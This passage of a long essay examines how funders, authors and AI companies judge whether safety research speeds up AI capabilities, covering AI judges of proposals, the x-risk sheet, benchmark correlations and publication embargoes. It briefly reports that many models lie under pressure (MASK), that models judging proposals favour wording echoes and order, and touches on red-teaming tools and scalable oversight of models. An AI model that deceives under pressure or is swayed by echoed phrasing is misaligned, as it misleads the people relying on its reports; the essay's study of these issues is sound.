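An AI judge appeals to funders because it can read every proposal at little cost. But almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested on the *TASTE* pairs did no better than chance. The models scored from about 41% to 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, but with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among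 the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so strength at other tasks did not guarantee good judgment about proposals.

The humans had an advantage in the comparison because they gave their labels after a discussion with a colleague, while the models judged alone. Without the discussion and the filter for confidence, the humans had also been close to chance. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, so some of the gap may reflect reasoning effort. It was the only model that improved with longer reasoning in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried.

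Some of the models' errors would matter a great deal in a funding round. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points on average. A funder that used such a model would probably reward applicants for echoing the wording of its call. If the call mentioned capability side effects, an applicant might win the model's preference just by adding a paragraph of the right phrases.

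Models do much better after training on past results. On the task set by Wen, Si and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored at about chance before extra training and 77% afterwards. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports almost the same result with a far smaller model. It uses 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

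Mule and colleagues split the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the model was trained on other ideas from the same years as those it judged. In that respect their main test was easier than a funder's task, which is to judge ideas newer than anything in the training data. Mule and colleagues also report that the model's skill carried over to 705 pairs from other fields, taken from papers published in 2024 or later, and to an independently built set of pairs.

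Both systems predict benchmark scores, and nobody has an equally large collection of past papers labelled by how much each accelerated AI. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) comes closest. It counts choosing projects that speed up AI progress as part of good research taste, and it uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations as a proxy. Leading models were poor at predicting that rate from summaries. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a flawed measure, and the flaw is serious for capability side effects because a company that quietly adopts a method adds nothing to the paper's citation count.

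AI models do far better when someone has already set the question and experiments can answer it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended research tasks typical of work at leading developers. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The score was a compute multiplier, so a score of 2 meant reaching the same result as a human expert with half the computing power. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

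The same contrast appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

This is a reason for a funder to have a model run a pilot of a proposed project rather than ask for its opinion of the proposal. *TasteVal* limited each run to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. With roughly that budget, an AI agent could apply a rough version of the truthfulness method to a small model, compare the result with a well-tuned original and report the change in general scores before the foundation decided. The foundation would then have a measurement of the effect instead of a guess, though the pilot would provide little evidence about effects at larger scale and none about what companies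 already do.

### What funders stand to gain

AI companies fund some outside safety research. They are the funders best able to recognise a capability gain, because they can compare a proposal with their own unpublished methods, which a foundation cannot do. But they also have the least reason to reject a proposal because it would produce one, since they profit when their models become more capable.

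Anthropic's Fellows Program shows how a company's needs can influence which research ideas are selected. Fellows have no access to the company's internal tools or data, but each project gets $15,000 a month or more for computing, and fellows have unlimited use of Claude. When Baig and colleagues had Claude write proposals in the style of the program, they told it that every idea "must be useful to anthropic" and that it should consider whether anyone would deploy the result. These instructions were written to build a test and are not the program's criteria for awarding places. They also have an innocent reason, which is that safety research protects people only if developers use it.

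Still, those instructions mention capabilities only as something a safety method might reduce. They tell the model to ask how much performance a method gives up for safety, a loss researchers call a safety tax. The invented truthfulness method would look ideal by that measure, because it makes a model more truthful and also improves its reasoning. A funder worried about side effects would see the same three points as a reason for caution.

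A company's commercial interest does not always favour capability gains. If the grant requires open publication, competitors get the method too. A company might therefore refuse to fund work whose side effects would help others catch up, or fund it and press to delay publication. Its decision would depend on the size of the side effect, but its motive would be to protect its lead over competitors.

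A philanthropic foundation does not sell AI models, so it avoids the most direct conflict of interest, but others can remain. If its donor owns shares in an AI company, the foundation's future budget may depend on that company's success. One paper would hardly move the share price, so this interest is more likely to affect which kinds of research the foundation supports than its verdict on a single proposal. Personal ties probably matter more to individual verdicts. Staff may hope to work at an AI company later, have friends there, or depend on its goodwill for their grantees' access to models. A foundation can reduce these pressures by publishing its holdings and keeping staff out of decisions in which they have a conflict. It will find it hard to avoid company ties altogether, because the outside experts who know most about frontier practice tend to be current or former employees of the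 companies.

A government ministry that funds safety research may also want its country's AI industry to grow, so it could regard any capability gains from that research as a bonus.

Every funder also wants its past grants to look good. A programme officer who has backed a project will want it to count as a safety success, and has little to gain from discovering two years later that it mainly improved models' reasoning scores. This bias doesn't depend on money from AI companies, and it grows once the funder has chosen which project to support.

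### What a weak judgment is good for

If experts are only a little better than chance at comparing proposals, a funder should be slow to reject one because a reviewer predicts a capability side effect. In a hypothetical round of 100 proposals, 20 would have a sizeable side effect of this kind. Suppose reviewers correctly identify 70% of those 20 and 70% of the other 80, which is generous given the evidence.

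| | Reviewers raise a concern | Reviewers raise no concern |
|---|---|---|
| 20 proposals with a sizeable side effect | 14 | 6 |
| 80 proposals without one | 24 | 56 |

Reviewers raise a concern about 38 proposals and are wrong about 24 of them. Rejecting all 38 would stop 14 projects with side effects, but also 24 without any. If the funder instead pays for all 38 on condition that the researchers run general tests with and without their method, it learns which 14 have side effects while the researchers can still decide what to publish. Researchers on the other 24 projects only have to run some extra tests. Where those tests are cheap, the funder should require them for every project, since reviewers missed six of the 20 with side effects.

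Grant conditions work only while the funder has leverage over the researchers. The funder can pay in stages and ask to see the test results before it releases the next payment, but after the last payment it has little more than the prospect of another grant. Requiring researchers to show the funder a draft before publication extends that leverage a little, although many universities would resist an outright veto over what their staff publish. Research also changes direction. The raters in *TASTE* had instructions to judge whether an idea was promising and to expect its scope to change later. A project can therefore acquire a capability side effect that was not in the proposal, so a check halfway through is more useful than a longer form at the start.

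Funders see many proposals side by side, which gives them some evidence about whether a grant would speed up AI capabilities. Other outsiders have almost none. If six groups independently propose the same training trick in one round, someone will probably publish it soon anyway, and rejecting one of the six will delay it very little. If only one group has proposed it in three years of calls, a grant may make it appear noticeably sooner. This evidence is imperfect because a detailed call for proposals will itself produce similar ideas, and because the funder never sees work done inside companies. But the funder can also check years later whether ideas from unfunded proposals appeared anyway. Researchers who argue that someone else would have done the work within six months could use that record as evidence.

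A funder could ask reviewers to record, for each proposal, how much they expect the method to change a few general test scores, and ask grantees to report the actual changes. After fifty grants, the funder would know whether its reviewers can predict these side effects and which reviewers to ask next time.

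## Authors as judges of their own papers

Grantees who report how their method changed a model's general test scores are judging their own work. They are well placed to do this because they can train a model with and without the method before anyone outside the project has heard of it. They also have more to lose than anyone else if the side effect is large.

### The six questions on the x-risk sheet

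Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 x-risk sheet has fifteen questions. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of an event that permanently curtails humanity's potential. Eight questions cover how the work would reduce such risks, six cover the balance between safety and capabilities, and one is for clarifications. The table lists the six questions on that balance, with answers that the team behind the invented truthfulness paper could honestly give.

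| Question | What authors must state | Answer for the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | How the work improves safety more than general capabilities | False answers fell by 12 points, general scores rose by 3 |
| Red teaming | One way the work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks | A developer might adopt the method just for the 3 points |
| General tasks (box) | Whether it makes progress on tasks usual in capabilities research | Tick, for reasoning and coding |
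| General goals (box) | Whether it helps research towards any goal on a long list | Tick |
| Correlation with general aptitude (box) | Whether education or general cognitive ability strongly predicts the skill | Probably a tick |
| Safety via capabilities (box) | Whether safety improves along with, or because of, other capabilities | Tick |

For the overview, Hendrycks and Mazeika think the simplest case is that the work improves safety without appreciably advancing capabilities as a side effect. They also suggest that authors anticipate objections or explain what would change their minds.

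For the red-teaming question, authors have to play devil's advocate and name a drawback of their own work. The question covers existential risks as well as capabilities, so authors can answer it without mentioning capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika do this themselves in a sample sheet for a paper on finding hidden triggers in neural networks. They write that reliable detection could lead armed forces to trust AI more.

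The boxes for general tasks and general goals are meant to catch obvious overlap with capabilities research. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick as evidence of a side effect, but not as proof. The list of goals includes classification, data compression, helpfulness, planning and recursive self-improvement, and authors should tick the box even if their work only facilitates research towards one of them. Almost every paper about language models would qualify if authors took this literally, so they must decide for themselves how literally to take it.

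The question about general aptitude is about people. If better-educated people reliably do better at a task, an AI that improves at it has probably become more capable in general. This is a rough guide, and Ren and colleagues later replaced it with a measurement across AI models.

Ticking "safety via capabilities" counts as evidence against the paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers do not need to advance capabilities, because rapid progress elsewhere has already given them plenty to work on.

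The instructions tell authors not to tick a box that does not apply, so an empty box can mean "no", "not applicable", or that nobody gave the question much thought. The favourable answer also takes no work, since authors can complete all six questions without running a test, finding out what leading developers already do, or estimating when someone else would have had the same idea.

### The two recommended measurements

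Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on its safety metric, such as accuracy under deliberate attack, and its effect on general scores. They say this in the body of their paper, but left no space for these measurements on the form.

Write *S* for the safety score and *G* for the general score. Authors run the same model with and without the method and report two differences:

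Δ*S* = *S*(with) − *S*(without)

Δ*G* = *G*(with) − *G*(without)

If ordinary progress raises *S* by β points for each point of *G*, a method improves the balance when Δ*S* > βΔ*G*.

In the invented paper, the share of answers that are not false rose from 70% to 82%, so Δ*S* is 12 and Δ*G* is 3. If β is 2, ordinary progress would have produced 6 of the 12 points, and the method improved the balance. If β is 4, ordinary progress would have produced all 12. The authors cannot find β from their own experiment because they need scores for a range of other models.

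Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a stricter standard for more cautious researchers, which is to avoid general side effects altogether. The invented paper fails this standard for any value of β.

A small test helps authors who hope to find no side effect. Suppose the general scores of 61 and 64 came from 1,000 questions. Chance alone would give each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 95% range for the gain would run from about −1 to +7. The authors could truthfully report no statistically significant change, but readers would learn much more from the range. With 10,000 questions, the range would be about 1.7 to 4.3. Comparing the two models question by question would narrow both ranges, while random differences between training runs would widen them.

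### What authors have written

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed sample sheets for five existing papers, including two of their own. Their most useful answer concerns *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, the team had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge on the sheet that this contributes to capabilities research, and add that other tools already offered similar speedups. That answer addresses novelty and acceleration, and a reader could check it by timing the code against the other tools. The two measurements would have missed the speedup because it didn't change any model's test scores.

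Another sample sheet covers a paper on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on distorted pictures. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training take more computation, and readers can confirm both in published results. Hendrycks and Mazeika also knew that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. They left the boxes empty because they considered this a one-off gain that wasn't part of the paper. They answered the red-teaming question with "N/A" for a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power.

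In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used inconsistencies between a model's answers to find errors when nobody could check the answers directly. For example, a model that forecasts the 100-metre world record should not predict a slower record for 2030 than for 2025. Their whole overview answer was "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper."

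Removing ideas from a paper is relevant to acceleration, because the paper then cannot spread them. But readers cannot check the removal, since they cannot see what Fluri and colleagues took out. The team can also still use those ideas in later work, so the answer covers the effect of the paper and not the effect of the research.

It is also unclear what they counted as a capabilities idea, since the paper includes prompts for making forecasts more consistent. In one, they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question. With that prompt, 2.9% of tests showed a serious conflict between the model's probability for an event and its probability for the opposite, compared with 12.6% with a prompt designed for a different kind of consistency. The benefit was narrow, because the opposite-question prompt did slightly worse on a test of whether forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, with 68.6% serious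 violations against 62.7%. Fluri and colleagues evidently did not regard a prompt like this as a capabilities idea, though it might well be one under Dean and Larsen's definition.

For red teaming, Fluri and colleagues accept that later efforts to make models pass their tests could improve capabilities, but they doubt that their paper is particularly likely to lead to this. Elsewhere on the sheet, they call it plausible that making models pass such tests would help safer systems outcompete more dangerous ones. The benefit and the harm depend on the same future work, but they were more willing to believe in the benefit. They left all four boxes empty, although they tested forecasting and "general prediction" comes first on the list of general goals.

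**Representation engineering** reads and adjusts the activity inside a model. A 2023 paper on it appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research*. The paper's sheet gives the more specific argument that general capabilities do not improve in any broad way, because the underlying model is fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour.

That answer concerns the measured effect, so readers can compare it with the paper's own results, which are less clear-cut. The researchers took answers from the internal activity of Llama 2 models instead of prompting the models with a few worked examples. Averaged over three model sizes, accuracy rose on all five ordinary question-answering tests, including one where it went from 48.4% to 59.2%. A variant of the method trains a small set of extra weights that users can merge into the model. Training these weights for honesty also raised accuracy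 on ordinary questions.

These gains do not establish a broad improvement, because the tests were multiple-choice and the researchers used some correct answers to choose which layer of the network to read. Still, leaving a model unchanged does not rule out a capability gain. A better prompt also leaves the model unchanged, and it can noticeably improve the model's work. For red teaming, the sheet mentions only the risk that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder, which is not a capability gain.

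Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that AI has to fit the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world at the same time. They write that their work could hasten AI only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might. A reader can confirm within minutes that the paper has no experiments and no training method for a developer to copy, so their answer about the measured effect is convincing.

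Hou and Green nevertheless ticked the box for safety via capabilities, perhaps because its wording also covers "the study of AI". A funder who counted ticks would conclude that an essay about society advances capabilities more than a set of tests for forecasting models does.

**Learning from experts.** Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) give the frankest answer in *The Expertise Problem*. They studied RLHF with simulated teachers who were each reliable on some comparisons and unreliable on others. When the algorithm always consulted the most expert teacher, the average reward rose from 259 to 890 on a simulated walking task and from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task. In the first answer on their sheet, they write that progress on this problem may generally improve researchers' ability to train models with human feedback.

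Readers can check the measured gain because the code is public. But capabilities researchers also try to raise reward on such tasks, and without a separate safety metric, nobody can calculate the balance between safety and capabilities. Daniels-Koch and Freedman also acknowledge that they used simple simulations and small models. An algorithm working with real people would not know in advance who the expert was.

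*HarmBench* (2024) is a set of tests for automated red teaming, meaning automated attempts to make a language model misbehave. In its sheet, the authors acknowledge that red-teaming tools could make AI more reliable and so give companies a stronger economic reason to deploy it with more autonomy. Few authors discuss this effect on adoption. The *HarmBench* authors conclude that their contribution against malicious use currently outweighs it, but they give no figures, so a reader can't check this conclusion.

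*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) comes closest to the two recommended measurements. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking, and a method for making a model unlearn that knowledge. The sheet's claim is that unlearning removes specific capabilities and does not improve general ones. According to the abstract, the method lowers scores on the hazardous questions and maintains general capabilities, so readers can compare the claim about measured effect with test results.

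Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that authors indicate what would change their minds. Fluri and colleagues, Hou and Green, *HarmBench* and *The WMDP Benchmark* do not do this in their overview answers.

### What became of the practice

A workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, once gave authors a financial reason to write about existential risk. Its organisers announced $50,000 in awards for papers that adequately explained their relation to it (*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*). To win, authors had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or strategies for reducing it. The announcement included no extra award for accurately estimating capability side effects.

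The sheet does not seem to have caught on. *The WMDP Benchmark* dates from March 2024, and later examples are hard to find, though some may be unnoticed in appendices. Even when the sheet was most popular, its use depended heavily on its designers. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote both 2024 papers and the representation engineering paper.

Measuring general capabilities has lasted better, but safety researchers usually do it for the opposite reason, to show that their method does no damage. For example, the abstract of *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) on the Center for AI Safety's page describes inputs that raise a measure of a model's wellbeing "without hurting capabilities". The same tests would also reveal an improvement, but authors who are looking for damage will treat a three-point rise as good news and may not investigate it. Someone who wants to estimate the side effects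 of recent papers on capabilities could start with these results.

The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers include Hendrycks and Mazeika, still publishes a rule for its own work. It does not pursue research that improves safety as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities. This rule would exclude the hypothetical truthfulness method if false answers fell because the model reasoned better, but not necessarily if the two changes happened together without one causing the other. To tell these cases apart, the team could raise the model's general score by three points in some unrelated way and see whether false answers fell as much.

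The Center for AI Safety gives no threshold for the rule, and its staff apply it to their own projects. The rule also doesn't cover some side effects. The Center lists three of its 2025 papers as capability benchmarks, including *Humanity's Last Exam*. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that concrete goals and metrics drive nearly all progress in machine learning. If they are right, a hard new test of general ability could speed up capabilities research. It would not break the rule, because a test does not improve any model. Such a test also helps outsiders follow how capable AI has become.

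### How well authors know their own work

Authors are better placed than anyone else to judge the measured effect. They can repeat a comparison with new random seeds, tune the original model as carefully as their own, and report the settings at which a gain disappeared. They also know about by-products left out of the results section, such as the faster text generation behind *Jiminy Cricket*.

Authors have an advantage as judges only in knowing their own method. University authors cannot see frontier practice, and company authors who can see it may still have to leave novelty off the sheet.

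Authors' careers also bias their judgment, and better information would not remove that bias. People probably most want their work to count as safety when they are defending years of effort, as Paul Christiano was when he assessed the impact of his own RLHF research. Authors also tend to fill in forms just before a deadline, after the last experiment, when an awkward answer would mean more work or a weaker paper, so even honest people look for wording that lets them submit.

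When researchers reassure people informally, they can tell a funder that their work is purely about safety and tell an employer that it improves the product. A published form commits them to one account, which critics can dispute point by point. This helps only if someone reads the forms and challenges weak answers. If funders and reviewers only check that the form is attached, authors will soon treat it as a formality.

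Direct evidence shows that authors are too optimistic about whether their own papers will be accepted, though this is a different question from whether a paper advances capabilities. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?* (Rastogi et al., 2022) surveyed people who had submitted work to NeurIPS 2021. Their median prediction was a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 25% of submissions. Unpredictable reviewers cannot explain such a large gap, because authors could have looked up the usual acceptance rate.

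Rastogi and colleagues also had co-authors rank their joint papers by scientific contribution. Co-authors disagreed about a third of the time. A sheet with a single answer for the whole team hides such disagreement. It would take little effort for each co-author to estimate the side effect separately, before seeing the test results, and for the team to print all the estimates in the paper beside the measured change.

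NeurIPS had tried self-assessment on a much larger scale in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. It replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the 2020 statements in *AI Ethics Statements* and concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance and openness about how it works. The x-risk sheet gives clearer guidance, because its questions are much more specific than a request to discuss impact, but it does not address incentives.

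### A check that does not rely on the authors

A reader can test part of an author's case without the author's help. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with general capabilities, so that readers know how far to trust a better score. The calculation needs only scores for a couple of dozen models, many of which are free to download, and Ren and colleagues have released their code.

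Ren and colleagues' most contentious results concern tests of alignment with human preferences. Scores on MT-Bench, in which an AI model marks answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a 78.7% correlation with the capabilities score. For Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two anonymous models, the correlation was 62.1%. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers could raise such scores without advancing safety. They add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test of something irrelevant would also have one.

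They also correlated safety scores with training compute, which they estimated where necessary as 6 × training tokens × parameters. The results were almost the same as with test scores, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena. Unlike the version based on test scores, this one relies on developers to disclose information. It will be harder to repeat for the newest commercial models, because their developers seldom publish the figures and outsiders have recently estimated them badly.

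Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low, but they use only 26 chat models. If those models were a random sample, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same few families.

Ren and colleagues also treat safety tests with correlations near 67.5% as barely distinct from capabilities, because their general tests had that average correlation with one another. But they compare safety tests with a blend of all the general tests, and general tests correlate more strongly with the blend than with each other. The blend accounts for 70.8% of the variation among chat models, so a typical general test should correlate with it at about √0.708, or 84%. By that standard, MT-Bench still looks much like a capabilities test, while Chatbot Arena measures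 something partly different.

Even if the correlation is reliable, somebody has to measure Δ*G*, because authors could choose a benchmark with a low correlation while their method makes the model much better at reasoning.

Several of the same researchers have since built a test that tries to avoid the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by measuring whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The abstract on the Center for AI Safety's page reports that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many models with high scores on truthfulness tests readily lied under pressure. The invented paper could include results from this test for its model with and without the method. If false answers fell by 12 points and the honesty score did not change, the method mostly made the model better informed,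 and the general gain would be much harder to dismiss as a by-product.

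## Internal review at AI companies

Researchers at an AI company need its permission to publish, even if they have carefully measured their method's side effects. The company's reviewers may approve a paper, ask for cuts, delay it or reject it. Most of what outsiders know about this process at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic comes from current and former staff, whose accounts are often anonymous and often summarized by a journalist.

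### Google DeepMind's embargo

The most specific account dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, the company held certain papers back for six months and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the embargoed papers as strategically sensitive generative AI work. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers from publication entirely.

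The Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists for its reporting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors, or that showed weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main AI model, compared with rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company in a commercial race might have been glad to publish such research, but perhaps managers did not want to start a quarrel.

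In these accounts, the scientists describe worries about competition and reputation but don't mention anyone asking whether a paper would speed up AI in general.

DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research. But in January 2026, its co-founder Demis Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that there was "so much commercial pressure" that companies could no longer share some work as openly. He called this a shame, but understandable.

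In August 2026 Hassabis handed operational control of DeepMind to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Nolan restated the 2025 rules that month and reported no change. She also reported that the tighter rules may have hurt the company. Tom Hurd, whose firm Zeki Data tracks AI researchers' careers, said they had coincided with DeepMind's trouble keeping staff. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI hired 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the preceding twelve months. Staff who leave still remember what they learned at DeepMind, even if the papers are under embargo.

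### OpenAI and Anthropic

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024 and explained why in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He wrote that OpenAI reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the review policy and thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits, but these had become too much for him. He also recommended OpenAI as a place to work, so he is unlikely to have been writing to damage it.

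Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left six months earlier, was harsher. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what counted as appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risks crucial.

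OpenAI's economists made a similar complaint in 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become more guarded about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. The team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to the executive in charge of global affairs. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the team, left that September, and his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED got the quotation from unnamed sources.

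In an online discussion in 2025, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, and that they had never met resistance to publishing any. A former colleague replied that they had met resistance on several projects. The employee then conceded that their experience was probably unusual and that, from what trusted people had told them, OpenAI probably had blocked some papers.

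The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told an outside researcher that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The outside researcher had the impression that Anthropic decided case by case and leaned towards publishing. A second employee, a senior researcher, later said that staff were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and both sources worked at Anthropic at the time.

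### Who is free to talk

People who leave over a refused paper have more reason to talk about review than people whose papers went through, so public accounts make review look worse than it is. Contracts that forbid staff to criticise the company can have the opposite effect. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, describes a non-disparagement agreement that many DeepMind staff in London signed as a condition of employment. Dozens of employees joined a discussion group about it, and one told the Post that even an unenforceable clause intimidates people. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires. The older contracts are still in dispute.

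OpenAI's firing of safety researchers in October 2026 may have a similar effect. The researchers had been involved in an investigation of the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three of them published a letter about the firing (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI alleged a breach of trust, while the researchers said that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The dispute was not about a paper, but an employee who knows that OpenAI held back a paper for a bad reason now has more cause to keep quiet.

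### What the company can find out

The company is better placed than any other judge to find out what a paper would do. In the invented example, the truthfulness method produced a three-point gain on a university's model. The company's engineers already use a similar trick, so they can train a model without it, keep the rest of their current recipe the same, and measure how much worse the model gets. If the score falls by only 0.4 points, most of the published gain overlaps with other techniques in the company's private baseline, and a competitor with a similar recipe would also gain about 0.4 points. By repeating the comparison at several model sizes, the engineers can learn whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale.

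For a new method, they would add the technique to the recipe instead of removing it. Conference reviewers and the foundation that funded the work could not run either experiment.

It is unclear whether anyone runs such experiments to inform a publication decision. The staff accounts describe approvals, delays and refusals, but don't mention a reviewer ordering a test. Computing power is scarce at frontier developers, and a manager who has to decide on a draft within days will probably ask a colleague for an opinion instead.

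Reviewers may also not see a capability gain as a drawback. The OpenAI employee in the online discussion wrote that the company explicitly encourages safety work that is also useful for capabilities, and that colleagues saw this usefulness as a merit and were generally confused by the idea that safety research should avoid it. If that is right, OpenAI's approval of a paper is no evidence that its effect on capabilities is small, because the reviewers may have noticed a large effect and welcomed it.

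### Two reasons for the same decision

Reviewers will want to hold a paper back if they think it would advance capabilities or help a competitor. Most papers with a new training method would do both, because competitors are the people most able to use it. An outsider who learns only that the company refused a paper cannot tell which concern led to the refusal, and the reviewer may not be sure either.

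Anthropic told the British parliamentary committee that the material redacted from METR's assessment was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Hassabis gives commercial pressure as the reason for secrecy, but he also counts the decline of open research among the things that slow AI down, and he told Albergotti that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". A company can therefore keep a paper secret for commercial reasons and sincerely believe that the secrecy also makes the world safer.

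The two reasons come apart for some papers, and those are the ones to watch.

| | Would help a competitor | Would not help a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Would advance capabilities | A training method that rivals lack. Both reasons favour holding it back. | A method that runs best on chips the company rents out. Only concern about capabilities favours holding it back. |
| Would not advance capabilities | Evidence that the company's model is less reliable than a rival's. Only commercial interest favours holding it back. | A new test for deception. Neither reason favours holding it back. |

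The complaints about DeepMind and OpenAI mostly concern papers in the lower left of the table. Neither a comparison in which Gemini does badly nor an estimate of lost jobs shows how to build a better model. If the companies held such papers back, it was to protect their business or their reputation. That makes commercial motives a good first guess when a company gives no reason for holding back a paper, though it doesn't prove that they would give false reasons for holding back a training method.

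Another clue to why a company withholds a method is whether it uses the method itself. A developer that feared the capability gain in anyone's hands would leave the method out of its next model, so one that uses the method in its products but refuses to publish it objects only to others having it. A serious defence of this position is that a capability gain does less harm in the hands of a careful developer than in everyone's. A company that believes it is careful can hold this view in good faith, but a company with no interest in safety would also use the method and refuse to publish it, so outsiders can't treat the view as evidence of good faith.

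### What a six-month delay does

An embargo reduces acceleration whatever the motive behind it. How much depends on how soon other groups would have found the method for themselves. Suppose that their chance of finding it is the same every month, and that half of all such methods turn up elsewhere within *m* months. If the company publishes after a delay of *d* months, the paper brings the method forward for everyone else by an average of

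*A* = (*m* / ln 2) × 2^(−*d*/*m*) months.

The first factor is the average time until someone else finds the method. The second is the chance that nobody has found it by the time the embargo ends. The author of the GPT-2-era proposal guessed that other groups usually catch up within about six months, so take *m* = 6:

| Delay before publication | Average acceleration for everyone else |
|---|---|
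| None | 8.7 months |
| 6 months | 4.3 months |
| 12 months | 2.2 months |

On these assumptions, a six-month embargo halves the acceleration. The reduction would be proportionally smaller for an unusual idea. If nobody else would have found a method for three years, publishing it after six months still brings it forward by two and a half years. Such methods have the largest side effects, but a fixed embargo delays them no longer than any others.

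The embargo also delays the safety benefit. That may be justified when a paper advances capabilities a lot and improves safety modestly, but when a paper doesn't advance capabilities, the delay only keeps other developers less safe for half a year. A company that chooses papers for embargo by their strategic value will embargo many that advance capabilities, since a useful capability gain has strategic value, but it will also embargo embarrassing papers that don't advance capabilities.

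### The argument that companies hoard safety research

Some safety researchers worry about "safety hoarding", in which a company keeps important safety results to itself for commercial gain. The example most relevant to capability side effects is scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check, such as reviewing a very long program.

One such method trains a second model to point out faults in the first model's code, so that human graders miss fewer of them. But reinforcement learning then trains the first model on the graders' more accurate judgments, which teaches it to write better code. The supervision method therefore improves both the company's control over the model and its product.

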